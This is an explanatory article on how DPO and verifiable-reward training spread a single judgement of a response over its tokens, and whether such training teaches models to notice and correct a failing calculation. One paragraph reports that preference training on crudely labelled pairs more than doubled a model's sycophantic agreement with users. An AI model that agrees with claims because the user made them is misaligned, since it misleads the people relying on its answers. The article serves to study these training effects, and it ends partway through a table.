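# Outcome-level training of language models (DPO and verifiable rewards) and whether it teaches them to notice a failing rollout

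## How models are trained on judgements of whole responses

A large language model writes its responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In much of the training that turns such a model into a usable assistant, developers attach a single judgement to a complete response and adjust the model to make responses of that kind more or less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses, with one marked as better. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program, such as an answer checker or a suite of software tests, to score each response.

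Neither DPO nor training with verifiable rewards marks where a response went wrong. Yet models trained this way often stop in the middle of a calculation, write "but wait", and redo a step, which looks very much like noticing that the response is failing. Whether outcome-level training can teach models to notice this and whether existing models do so are separate questions, and both depend on how the training works.

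### Tokens, prefixes and rollouts

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and everything written so far, which together are called the prefix. A sampling routine draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the routine draws an end marker. The policy is the model itself, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to next tokens. A rollout is one complete response drawn from the policy.

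*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the next state is the prefix with that token appended. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Training on a judgement of the whole response pushes this sum up or down, so a single judgement acts on every token.

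In *Lecture 5* of his course on post-training, Lambert uses the problem of finding the sum of all primes below 20. The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, the running totals are 5, 10, 17, 28, 41, 58 and 77, and a checker gives a reward of 1 for the answer 77. Suppose that in one rollout the model reaches 28 and then mistakenly writes 28 + 13 = 31. Generation only appends, so the 31 stays in the prefix. The model can continue to 48 and then 67, and score 0, or it can correct the mistake later in the response.

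### The order of training in Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI has released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of their training. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Two shorter stages of the same kind follow, one on 100 billion tokens of selected material and one on long documents. Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses token by token. For Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out long reasoning before it answers, the developers used about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning written by other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

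Training on judgements of whole responses begins only after this. The Think model goes through DPO on up to 200,000 prompts and then RLVR on about 105,000. A second variant, Olmo 3 Instruct, answers without the long reasoning. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), it branches off after the reasoning SFT and has its own rounds of SFT, DPO and RLVR. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same three phases for the previous generation, which adopted them from an earlier recipe, Tülu 3.

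The case for putting DPO before RLVR rests on two comparisons by Ettinger and colleagues. In the first, more SFT on the preferred responses from their DPO pairs lowered a 7-billion-parameter development model's benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same responses, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 72.9. The improvement therefore came from the contrast between responses, not from the good responses alone. In the second comparison, SFT alone scored 70.1, SFT with DPO 72.7, SFT with RLVR 71.9, and all three together 74.1. These last four figures come from single runs, so gaps of one or two points deserve some caution. RLVR also doesn't technically require DPO first, since the same team applied it directly to the pretrained model in a variant named RL-Zero.

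A finished model's behaviour is hard to trace to one stage of training. Olmo 3 was trained on other models' reasoning traces during SFT, and on some earlier, in the 100-billion-token stage. If the finished model writes "wait", it may have learned to do so by imitating those traces, from the preference pairs, from the verifiable rewards or from some mixture of these.

### Where the judgement comes from

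Preference training began with human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert's *Lecture 6* explains that DPO replaces the last two steps with a single loss computed on the pairs of responses, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

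Developers can now label preference pairs without human judges and without comparing the two responses. For Olmo 3 Think, the developers had a strong model, Qwen3 32B, write one response to each prompt and a much weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B, write the other. They labelled the strong model's response as preferred. If the weak model answered correctly and the strong one made a mistake, the pair would still favour the wrong answer. The rule works on average because the strong model is right far more often.

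Training on crude labels for whole responses can apparently also teach a model behaviour that nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides an Olmo 3 preference set into 125,000 pairs labelled by model strength, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with a claim because the user made it) more than doubled after DPO and remained elevated through RLVR. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone gave a lower rate than training on the strength-based pairs alone.

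In pure RLVR, a program judges each response. Olmo 3's mathematics checker normalises the final answer, compares it with a reference answer using a computer algebra package, and returns 1 or 0. For code, a program runs the response against test cases, and the developers tried both the fraction passed and an all-or-nothing score as the reward. For instructions with checkable constraints, the reward is 1 only if the response meets every constraint. General chat has no such test, so another language model grades the response between 0 and 1. Chat makes up about a fifth of the prompts in the Think model's RLVR stage, and the rewards for those prompts are not strictly verifiable.

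### Value, advantage and whose mistakes they are

The value of a prefix is the average reward the policy would earn if it continued from there. With a reward of 1 or 0, this is its chance of reaching the right answer. If the model answers the primes question correctly in 60 per cent of its rollouts, the value of the prompt alone is 0.6. After four correct additions, with the total at 28, fewer chances remain to make a mistake, and the value might be 0.7. Once the model has written 28 + 13 = 31, the value might drop to 0.2, which is its chance of recovering from the error. For a policy that never rechecked its work, that chance would be close to zero.

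The advantage of a token is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average from the same prefix. Because the next state is the old text plus the token, and the reward comes only at the end, the advantage equals the change in value from adding the token. Writing 31 has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. If the rollout then continues to 67, the value falls from 0.2 to 0. This further loss of 0.2 comes from the tokens after the error, where the model could have corrected it but did not. The changes over the whole rollout (+0.1, −0.5 and −0.2) add up to −0.6, which is the final reward minus the value of the prompt.

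The value of a prefix can't be observed directly, and estimating it by sampling many continuations would take a lot of compute. Olmo 3's RLVR stage instead takes the reward of the finished rollout, subtracts the average reward of the rollouts sampled for the same prompt, and uses the result for every token. If six rollouts in ten are right, each token of a wrong one receives −0.6, including the tokens of correct steps such as 2 + 3 = 5. The developers also filtered prompts by success rate. For the 7B model, they drew eight rollouts per prompt from the starting checkpoint and discarded prompts that the model solved more than 62.5 per cent of the time.

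A value is defined for a particular policy, so it matters which model wrote the rollouts used in training. Training is on-policy when the text comes from the current model, and off-policy when it comes from another model or an older copy. The Olmo 3 Think preference pairs are off-policy because two Qwen models wrote all the responses. The pairs therefore contain Qwen's mistakes, and Olmo might never write 28 + 13 = 31 but might make other mistakes that no pair contains. For OLMo 2, the developers had also included responses from their own development models.

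RLVR samples from the model being trained, so it is much closer to on-policy, though not strictly on-policy. Olmo 3's reasoning rollouts average more than 10,000 tokens, and to save time the system loads new weights while responses are still being generated, so a rollout can begin under one version of the model and finish under a later one.

### One objective behind both methods

DPO and RLVR look quite different in operation, but a single objective connects them:

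maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y is a response generated by the policy π, and r(x, y) is the reward for that response. E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from earlier in training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. Each response's probability under π is divided by its probability under π_ref, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over responses generated by π. It is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities and grows as π gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under π_ref. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

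Lambert derives the exact solution. The ideal policy's probability for each response is the reference's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the primes example, where the success rate starts at 60 per cent, setting β = 1 raises the probability of every correct response by a factor of about 2.7 relative to every wrong one, and the success rate rises to 80 per cent. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and almost no errors remain.

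The same arithmetic applies partway through a response. If the reference policy recovers from the prefix that ends in 31 20 per cent of the time, the trained policy at β = 1 recovers about 40 per cent of the time. In principle, rewarding only the final answer therefore favours recovery, but it favours every route to recovery equally. A policy that adds up every sum twice, whether or not anything has gone wrong, earns the same reward on this problem as one that detects the slip.

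Both methods depart from the formula in practice. Shen and colleagues point out that DPO optimises a loss on preference data instead of expected reward itself. That loss is derived from the shared objective and still contains β. In RLVR the penalty is optional. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that retrained a small OLMo 2 model, kept it with a coefficient of 0.01. Olmo 3's developers removed it (β = 0) because this allowed freer updates and they saw no instability as a result. Lambert says that removing the penalty is usual for single-turn mathematics, and that it is returning in long training runs with tools.

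### Three claims inside "it noticed"

Suppose the model writes 28 + 13 = 31 and then continues, "wait, 28 + 13 is 41". Saying that the model noticed its mistake combines three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim about behaviour is that the model writes corrections. A researcher can establish this from transcripts by counting phrases such as "wait" and checking whether the text before each one contained an error and whether the text after it repaired that error. Both checks matter because a model that writes "wait" every few lines will sometimes write it after a real mistake by chance.

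As a language model processes text, it computes a vector of activations at each token position, called its hidden state, which may differ between rollouts that are failing and rollouts that are not. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts the outcome from hidden states. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a similar probe, a linear regression on hidden states and the model's uncertainty about its tokens. It predicted expected reward about as well as a separate value model the size of the policy, and often better, in tests on mathematics, code, tool use and instruction following.

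That is good evidence that the activations carry information about success, but for each rollout, Choi and colleagues trained the probe to predict the average reward of the *other* rollouts for the same prompt. They wanted a baseline for reinforcement learning, and a baseline that depends on the response it helps to score would bias the update. The probe therefore estimates how likely the model is to solve the primes problem in general. It could do this perfectly without indicating that the present rollout has just gone wrong at 31. Evidence that a model notices a failing rollout has to come from comparing failed and successful attempts by the same model at the same prompt, where the difficulty of the problem is constant and so cannot predict the outcome.

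The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, so that the state marking the failure causes the correction. Neither transcripts nor probes can show whether this is true. A regression may extract from activations a quantity that the model's later computation does not use, and the model may write "wait" because of the visible text or habit, without using that quantity. In Choi and colleagues' method, the training program uses the probe's estimate to compute advantages, but the policy does not use that estimate to write its next token.

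Supporting the claim requires an intervention. An experimenter keeps the text fixed at 28 + 13 = 31, changes the part of the hidden state that the probe uses, and checks whether the model corrects the error more or less often. As a control, the experimenter makes changes of the same size in unrelated directions, because almost any large enough change to the activations will affect what a model writes next.

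## How one reward reaches every token in reinforcement learning

Training on outcomes can teach a model to notice a failing rollout only if the reward at the end of the text changes the probabilities of tokens in the middle. In RLVR, the policy gradient does this by using a sample of scored rollouts to compute a change in the model's weights.

### From a score to an update

Training aims to raise J, the average reward over the policy's rollouts. J is a sum over all possible responses y, each contributing its probability p(y) times its reward R(y). A change in the weights alters p(y) but not R(y), so the gradient ∇J (the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest) is the sum of R(y) · ∇p(y). No one can add this up over every possible response. As Shen and colleagues set out, the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p turns the sum into an average over responses that the policy itself writes,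 which a trainer can estimate from a sample. Since log p(y) is a sum with one term per token, the result is

∇J = E[ R(y) · Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | prefix_t) ]

Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one token more likely given the text before it, and the same reward multiplies every term.

With rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong rollout contributes nothing to the gradient, and a correct one raises the probability of all its tokens, however easy the problem was. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline b from the reward R. A good baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy, and the average gradient stays the same as long as b doesn't depend on the tokens the policy chose. This is because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0 and the terms that b multiplies cancel on average. If b is the value of the prompt, R − b is the advantage of the whole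 rollout.

### The advantage in GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, estimates the baseline from a group of rollouts for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for the success and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each failure. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage.

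When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens often. A policy that solves a problem 90 per cent of the time will get all eight answers right in 43 per cent of groups of eight. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, drew eight rollouts for each problem in two common training sets and found mixed results on only 46.9 per cent of the problems in one and 27.1 per cent in the other.

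Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. The division triples the advantages when one rollout in eight succeeds, but only doubles them when four do. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias and recommends dropping the division. Olmo 3's RLVR stage avoids this bias because it only subtracts the mean.

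### The uniform-credit theorem

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026), a workshop paper, proves that GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token position in a rollout if the only reward comes at the end and training doesn't discount later rewards. From any position, the reward still to come is the final reward, and GRPO computes its baseline once for the whole group, so neither term depends on the position. The theorem leaves out the standard deviation, but that is also a single number per group, so including it would still give every token in a rollout the same advantage.

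The theorem describes GRPO's estimate of the advantage. The true advantages differ from token to token, as they did in the primes example, where writing 31 lowered the expected reward by 0.5 and most other tokens lowered it by little or nothing. A learned critic, a second network that estimates the value of each prefix, would turn the same final reward into different advantage estimates at different positions.

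Mishra and colleagues call uniform credit a failure of credit assignment and suggest that GRPO is poorly suited to learning which step in a chain of reasoning matters. They are clearly right about a single rollout, since one number can't show which of a thousand tokens led to it. But training uses many rollouts, and larger groups learned faster when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. This happened even though the updates from each group lay mostly along about two directions, whether the group had two, four or eight rollouts. They attribute the faster learning to a better estimate of the direction that separates successes from failures.

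### What is left after averaging

Suppose the policy solves the primes problem 60 per cent of the time and sometimes opens with "Let's see", which doesn't affect its chances of success. If we leave out the division by the standard deviation, each success has an advantage of +0.4 and each failure has an advantage of −0.6. Of ten rollouts that open with "Let's see", about six succeed and four fail. Each rollout raises or lowers the probability of the phrase, but these changes cancel because 6 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.6 = 0.

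Suppose 1,000 rollouts have reached the correct running total of 28, and 900 then write 41 while 100 make the error of writing 31. If the value is 0.7 at this point and 0.2 after the error, then 20 of the 100 rollouts with the error succeed, as do 680 of the other 900. The average push on 31 is (20 × 0.4 − 80 × 0.6) / 100 = −0.40. The average push on 41 is (680 × 0.4 − 220 × 0.6) / 900 = +0.16. Training therefore makes the error less likely, even though no checker evaluated that line.

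In general, the average push on a token is the success rate after it minus the baseline. The part shared by all possible next tokens cancels, for the same reason that a baseline does, leaving the token's true advantage. So the policy gradient credits the right tokens on average. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this when rewards are 1 or 0, because it changes the weight of the whole prompt, not the relative credit of tokens within it.

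He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* that the information the next token carries about the final reward is at most the entropy of the policy's distribution at that point, which measures how uncertain the choice was. A token that the policy was certain to write appears in both successes and failures, so it can't help distinguish them.

Giving every token the same credit makes the updates noisy. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) split a rollout's advantage into hypothetical contributions from each token, and point out that each token's update includes the contributions of all the others. Suppose that only one token in a rollout affects the outcome. As the rollout gets longer, the useful part of the update stays the same size, while the noise from T irrelevant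 tokens grows roughly as √T. Keeping the ratio of signal to noise constant therefore requires a number of rollouts proportional to T, or a hundred times as many at 10,000 tokens as at 100. Deep in a long response, the exact prefix will also never recur, so the noise has to cancel across similar prefixes, through the weights they share.

This noise may do less harm than the calculation suggests. As a diagnostic, Li and colleagues multiplied each token's advantage by a random number between 0 and 1, which adds noise without changing the update's average direction. The scores barely moved: 51.1 against 51.3 for plain GRPO on one 7-billion-parameter model, 56.8 against 57.3 on another, and 47.8 for both methods on a smaller one. Weighting tokens by their influence on the answer beat plain GRPO by about two points, so finer credit can still help. However, these runs capped responses at 1,024 tokens,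 and Olmo 3's reasoning rollouts average ten times that length.

### A rollout that errs and recovers

In the earlier group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the one successful sample might have written 28 + 13 = 31, then "wait", then the correct 41, and gone on to reach 77. All its tokens have an advantage of +1.73, so this sample reinforces the error as strongly as the correction.

The error may even be reinforced more than the correction. He and colleagues derive that the update to a sampled token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, is proportional to A · (1 − π), where π is the token's probability. If the policy gave 31 a probability of 0.1, the factor is 1.73 × 0.9 = 1.56. If it then gave the corrected 41 a probability of 0.95, because the right sum was nearly certain after "wait", the factor is 1.73 × 0.05 = 0.09. The logits of unlikely tokens in a successful rollout increase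 the most, and an error in an otherwise competent solution is usually an unlikely token.

Other rollouts undo this, because most of those that contain 31 fail, and their pushes outweigh the one from the lucky recovery. Writing "wait" after 31 raises the chance of success if a real repair tends to follow. Its average push is then positive, and the size depends on how often the policy can still rescue such a rollout. Writing "wait" after a correct 41 doesn't change the chance of success, so its average push is zero.

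Outcome rewards can therefore teach a policy to write "wait" specifically after errors, even when the errors aren't labeled. This works only if the model processes the two prefixes differently in a way that training can build on. If it processed them identically, any push towards "wait" after 31 would raise the probability of "wait" equally after 41, and the model would learn to recheck everything.

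### Training on successes alone or failures alone

Researchers have separated the updates from successes and failures and trained on each alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. One run used only the correct rollouts, each with a reward of +1, and another used only the wrong ones, each with a reward of −1. The team measured Pass@k, the percentage of problems solved in at least one of k attempts.

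| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

A model that never received a positive reward nearly matched GRPO on single attempts and kept the range of problems it could solve over many attempts. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the differences in the last column amount to one to three problems, but the gap between 91.2 and 96.9 on MATH is harder to attribute to chance. A second model, Qwen3-4B, scored 94.0 on MATH with single attempts when trained only on failures, against 93.9 with GRPO, while training only on successes didn't improve it.

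The result is odd given the argument about baselines. Giving −1 to failures and 0 to successes is the same as giving +1 to successes and 0 to failures, then subtracting a baseline of 1, so both schemes have the same average gradient. With unlimited samples and tiny steps, the two runs would have produced the same model, so the difference must come from finite samples and details of the update.

Zhu and colleagues explain this by how a single update moves probability. Reinforcing a sampled token takes probability from every alternative, including those leading to other correct solutions that weren't sampled. Over many updates, the policy narrows to the solutions it found first. Penalising a sampled token moves its probability to the alternatives, with the largest share going to those that were already most likely. If the model samples 31 where 41 has a probability of 0.9, penalising 31 mostly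 raises the probability of 41. On this account, learning from failures works by shifting the model towards alternatives it already rated as likely, so it would help much less if those were also wrong.

Mu and colleagues reported a similar result at about the same time for two models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to produce long reasoning. They computed GRPO advantages as usual, then dropped either the successful or the failed rollouts. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.8 to 36.4 with both kinds of rollout, 35.0 with failures only and 34.0 with successes only. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on successes alone lowered the score from 55.3 to 49.2, while training on failures alone left it roughly unchanged.

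Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of training on failures alone, and got better results by keeping the successes at a tenth of their weight. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) later repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, and the results varied by model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on failures alone kept up with standard training at 32 attempts. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters, while training on successes alone taught the model to guess answers without working them out. On the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, training on either kind of rollout alone harmed the model.

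Mu and colleagues had used that same distilled model and found failures sufficient. The weighting may explain the disagreement. GRPO's advantages give a failure little weight when the policy nearly always fails the problem, and none when it always does. Tang and colleagues followed Zhu's set-up, and if they kept its fixed penalty of −1, failures on problems the policy couldn't solve would have kept pushing it away from whatever it wrote. Training on failures alone now seems to be enough only for certain models and training lengths. The narrower claim that failures deserve at least as much weight as successes has better support. Tang and colleagues got their best validation scores on Qwen2.5-Math-7B when they weighted successes half as much as failures.

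He and colleagues divided the updates further, by whether the policy was uncertain at each token. Updates restricted to low-entropy tokens helped early, but the gains then levelled off. In successful rollouts, these updates needed 5.5 times as many steps as updates on high-entropy tokens to reach the same accuracy. In failed rollouts, updates on high-entropy tokens converged about 1.5 times faster. These results fit the averaging argument, though they come from one model on one 30-problem test.

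### Dividing by response length

The original form of GRPO also divides each rollout's summed update by the number of tokens in the rollout. In the example group, a failed rollout of 500 tokens then contributes −0.58 / 500 ≈ −0.0012 per token, and one of 5,000 tokens contributes a tenth of that. Liu and colleagues point out that this favours shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones. They found the same division in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm that uses a critic.

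Responses got steadily longer while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias from dividing by length may account for some of the growth. When they removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong responses stopped getting longer and reasoning performance held up. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes the same objection, and adds that a simpler fine-tuning method also produced longer outputs when the training data included both right and wrong responses.

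Dividing by length also breaks the averaging argument, because a response's length depends on its tokens. Suppose writing "wait" leads to 500 extra tokens of rechecking and never changes the outcome. Without the division, the average push on "wait" is zero. With the division, the average weight on a token is (v − p) / (std × length), where v is the chance of success from that prefix and p is the group's success rate. If the rollout is going better than average, this weight is positive and the extra tokens shrink it, so training discourages "wait". If the rollout is going worse than average, the weight is negative and the extra tokens bring it closer to zero, so training encourages "wait". A model whose hidden states separated the two cases could learn to write useless rechecks mainly in failing rollouts. A count of corrections would then show them clustered around failure, even though they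 fixed nothing. The formula gives the direction of this effect but not its size.

The DAPO method instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group's responses, so every token in the group has equal weight per unit of advantage. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares the two ways of dividing and reports that GRPO's version left wrong responses much longer than correct ones on the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

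*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that length bias has little effect in GRPO, because the contributions of successes and failures roughly balance within each step. It argues that the bias is more serious in GSPO, a variant that compares the new and old policies on whole responses instead of single tokens. The contributions do balance in GRPO, since the advantages in a group add up to zero, but this doesn't remove the separate incentives to shorten successes and lengthen failures. The gap on Qwen3-1.7B-Base suggests that these incentives can still be large under GRPO.

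## How DPO spreads a preference over tokens, and where the probability goes

DPO also turns one judgement into changes at every token, but it doesn't compute advantages. Its loss depends only on how much the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses have changed from their values under the reference policy.

### From the shared objective to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective that DPO shares with RLVR. Taking the logarithm of its exact solution π*, the reference policy reweighted by e^(r/β), and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

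r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that rescales the probabilities for prompt x so they sum to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it impractical to compute. DPO doesn't need it, because a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choice, gives the probability that a judge prefers response y_w to response y_l as σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels in the subtraction.

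DPO then puts the model in training, π, in the place of the unknown π*. Write Δ(y) for the log-ratio log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which is positive if training has made a response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The margin and the loss for one pair are

m = β [ Δ(y_w) − Δ(y_l) ],  loss = −log σ(m)

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. Preference data therefore show which response is better but not whether either is good.

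If each pair has one fixed label, as in Olmo 3's pairs of responses from a strong and a weak model, a wider margin always lowers the loss on that pair, so no finite margin minimizes it. In the Bradley–Terry model, judges sometimes pick the worse response, and those contrary choices would keep the margin finite.

### One weight for every token, and a shared opening that cancels

The update that lowers the loss on a pair points in the direction

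β σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

The factor σ(−m) is near 1 when the model ranks the pair wrong by a wide margin and near 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model's output degenerate. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so m = 0 and the factor is 0.5. With β = 0.1, each token's weight is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, positive in the preferred response and negative in the rejected one. As in GRPO, correct steps and mistakes in the same response get the same weight.

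Text that both responses share at the beginning is an exception. Suppose both reach "28 + 13 =" in the same words, then the preferred response continues with 41 and the rejected one with 31. Each shared token has the same probability in both responses because the prompt and all earlier text are the same, so its two terms cancel exactly in the loss and the gradient. Learning starts where the responses diverge, by raising the logit of 41 and lowering the logit of 31. After that, the cancellation is no longer exact. Both responses may continue with "+ 17 =", but the model computes different probabilities for those tokens because they follow 41 in one response and 31 in the other.

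DPO could use this to teach recovery without teaching the error. If both responses contain 28 + 13 = 31 and only the preferred one follows it with "wait", the error cancels and the update favours "wait" over carrying on. In GRPO, a successful rollout with the same text would also reinforce 31. *GPO* (2025) analyses pairs of single steps that follow a shared prefix. It proves that if the reference policy wrote both steps and the preferred one has the higher advantage, the best policy for the DPO loss weights each step's log-probability by the exponential of its advantage.

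The two complete responses in a preference pair rarely share much text. In Olmo 3's pairs, the two Qwen responses probably diverge within a few words. From that point on, DPO reinforces every mistake in the preferred response and penalises every correct step in the rejected one. DPO needs many pairs to separate the tokens that matter from the rest, much as the policy gradient needs many rollouts.

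Some variants of DPO give tokens different weights. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replace β with a value that depends on each token's reward, and report win rates up to 7.5 points above the best baseline on instruction-following benchmarks. They take the token rewards from the log-ratios of a model already trained with DPO, so the weights contain no new evidence about which token was at fault.

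### What the log-ratios mean at the optimum

Although the weights are uniform, the policy that DPO aims for treats tokens very differently. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the loss again with tokens as the actions. If the reward arrives only at the end, the best policy satisfies, for each token before the last,

β log [ π*(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix) ] = V*(prefix + token) − V*(prefix)

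V* is the value of a prefix under the best policy, after subtracting the KL penalty. The right-hand side is therefore that policy's advantage for the token. The Q-function in the title is the reinforcement learning term for the expected future reward of each action. The paper shows that a language model's logits can be read as the best Q-function for some reward.

For a reward of 1 or 0, V* equals β log (1 − p + p · e^(1/β)), where p is the reference policy's chance of success from that prefix. In the primes example, p was 0.7 at the running total of 28 and 0.2 after the model wrote 31. With β = 1, V* falls from 0.79 to 0.30, so the best policy writes 31 about 0.61 times as often as the reference. If the reference makes this slip 10 per cent of the time, the best policy makes it 6.1 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1 the figure is 2.9 per cent, and the best policy then recovers from nearly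 every slip, so it doesn't need to eliminate them.

The log-ratios don't determine a unique reward for each token. If Φ is any function of the prefix that equals zero at the end of a response, we can add Φ(prefix + token) − Φ(prefix) to each token's reward without changing the preferences or the best policy. Over a whole response these additions sum to −Φ(prompt), so the total rewards of both responses to a prompt change by the same amount. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward shaping. A judge who objects to the slip itself and one who objects only to the wrong final answer can produce identical data, and DPO would learn the same log-ratios from both.

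Rafailov and colleagues tested the token-level reading on a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In their main example, a post's writer has been offered an entry-level job at $38,000. The researchers edited a correct summary to say the offer was $250,000 for a management position, then coloured each token by its log-ratio. The false salary and job title stood out, while the other tokens had similar values in both versions.

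This example suggests that DPO can learn to penalise specific tokens from judgements of whole summaries. However, the paper shows only a few chosen examples, gives no error rate over a test set, and calls the result qualitative. A summariser given further ordinary fine-tuning might also have become less likely to write $250,000, but the comparison doesn't include one. The experimenters also planted both errors. The text after the false salary kept normal log-ratios, which is good for credit assignment but doesn't show whether the model would have gone back to correct the figure. Computing a log-ratio requires comparing probabilities from two models, which the trained model doesn't do when it writes.

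### Equal losses with very different probabilities

If β = 0.1, the preferred response has a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −3, then the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474. The preferred response is about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference.

Suppose the log-ratios are now −8 for the preferred response and −13 for the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (−8 + 13) = 0.5, so the loss is again 0.474 and the next update has the same weight. Yet the preferred response is now about 3,000 times less likely than under the reference. In a 200-token response, a fall of about 4 per cent in the probability of each token produces this.

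In DPO, the probability of preferred responses can fall while the loss improves, which is called likelihood displacement. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning before DPO. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses, which makes those responses typical of its outputs. For responses sampled from the reference, the average log-ratio Δ equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. The preferred responses should therefore become less likely on average. In experiments without this fine-tuning, the preferred responses kept positive log-ratios.

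*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports a stronger conclusion from the literature, that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of the preferred response. The identity doesn't justify this in general, because it concerns an average over samples from the reference model, and the preferred responses may not resemble those samples. It also doesn't determine how large the fall will be or which responses will gain probability.

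### Training on a single pair

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested DPO in a setting with few complications. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one token as the preferred answer and another as the rejected one. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

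| Model | Preferred / rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", "yes", "yeah" |
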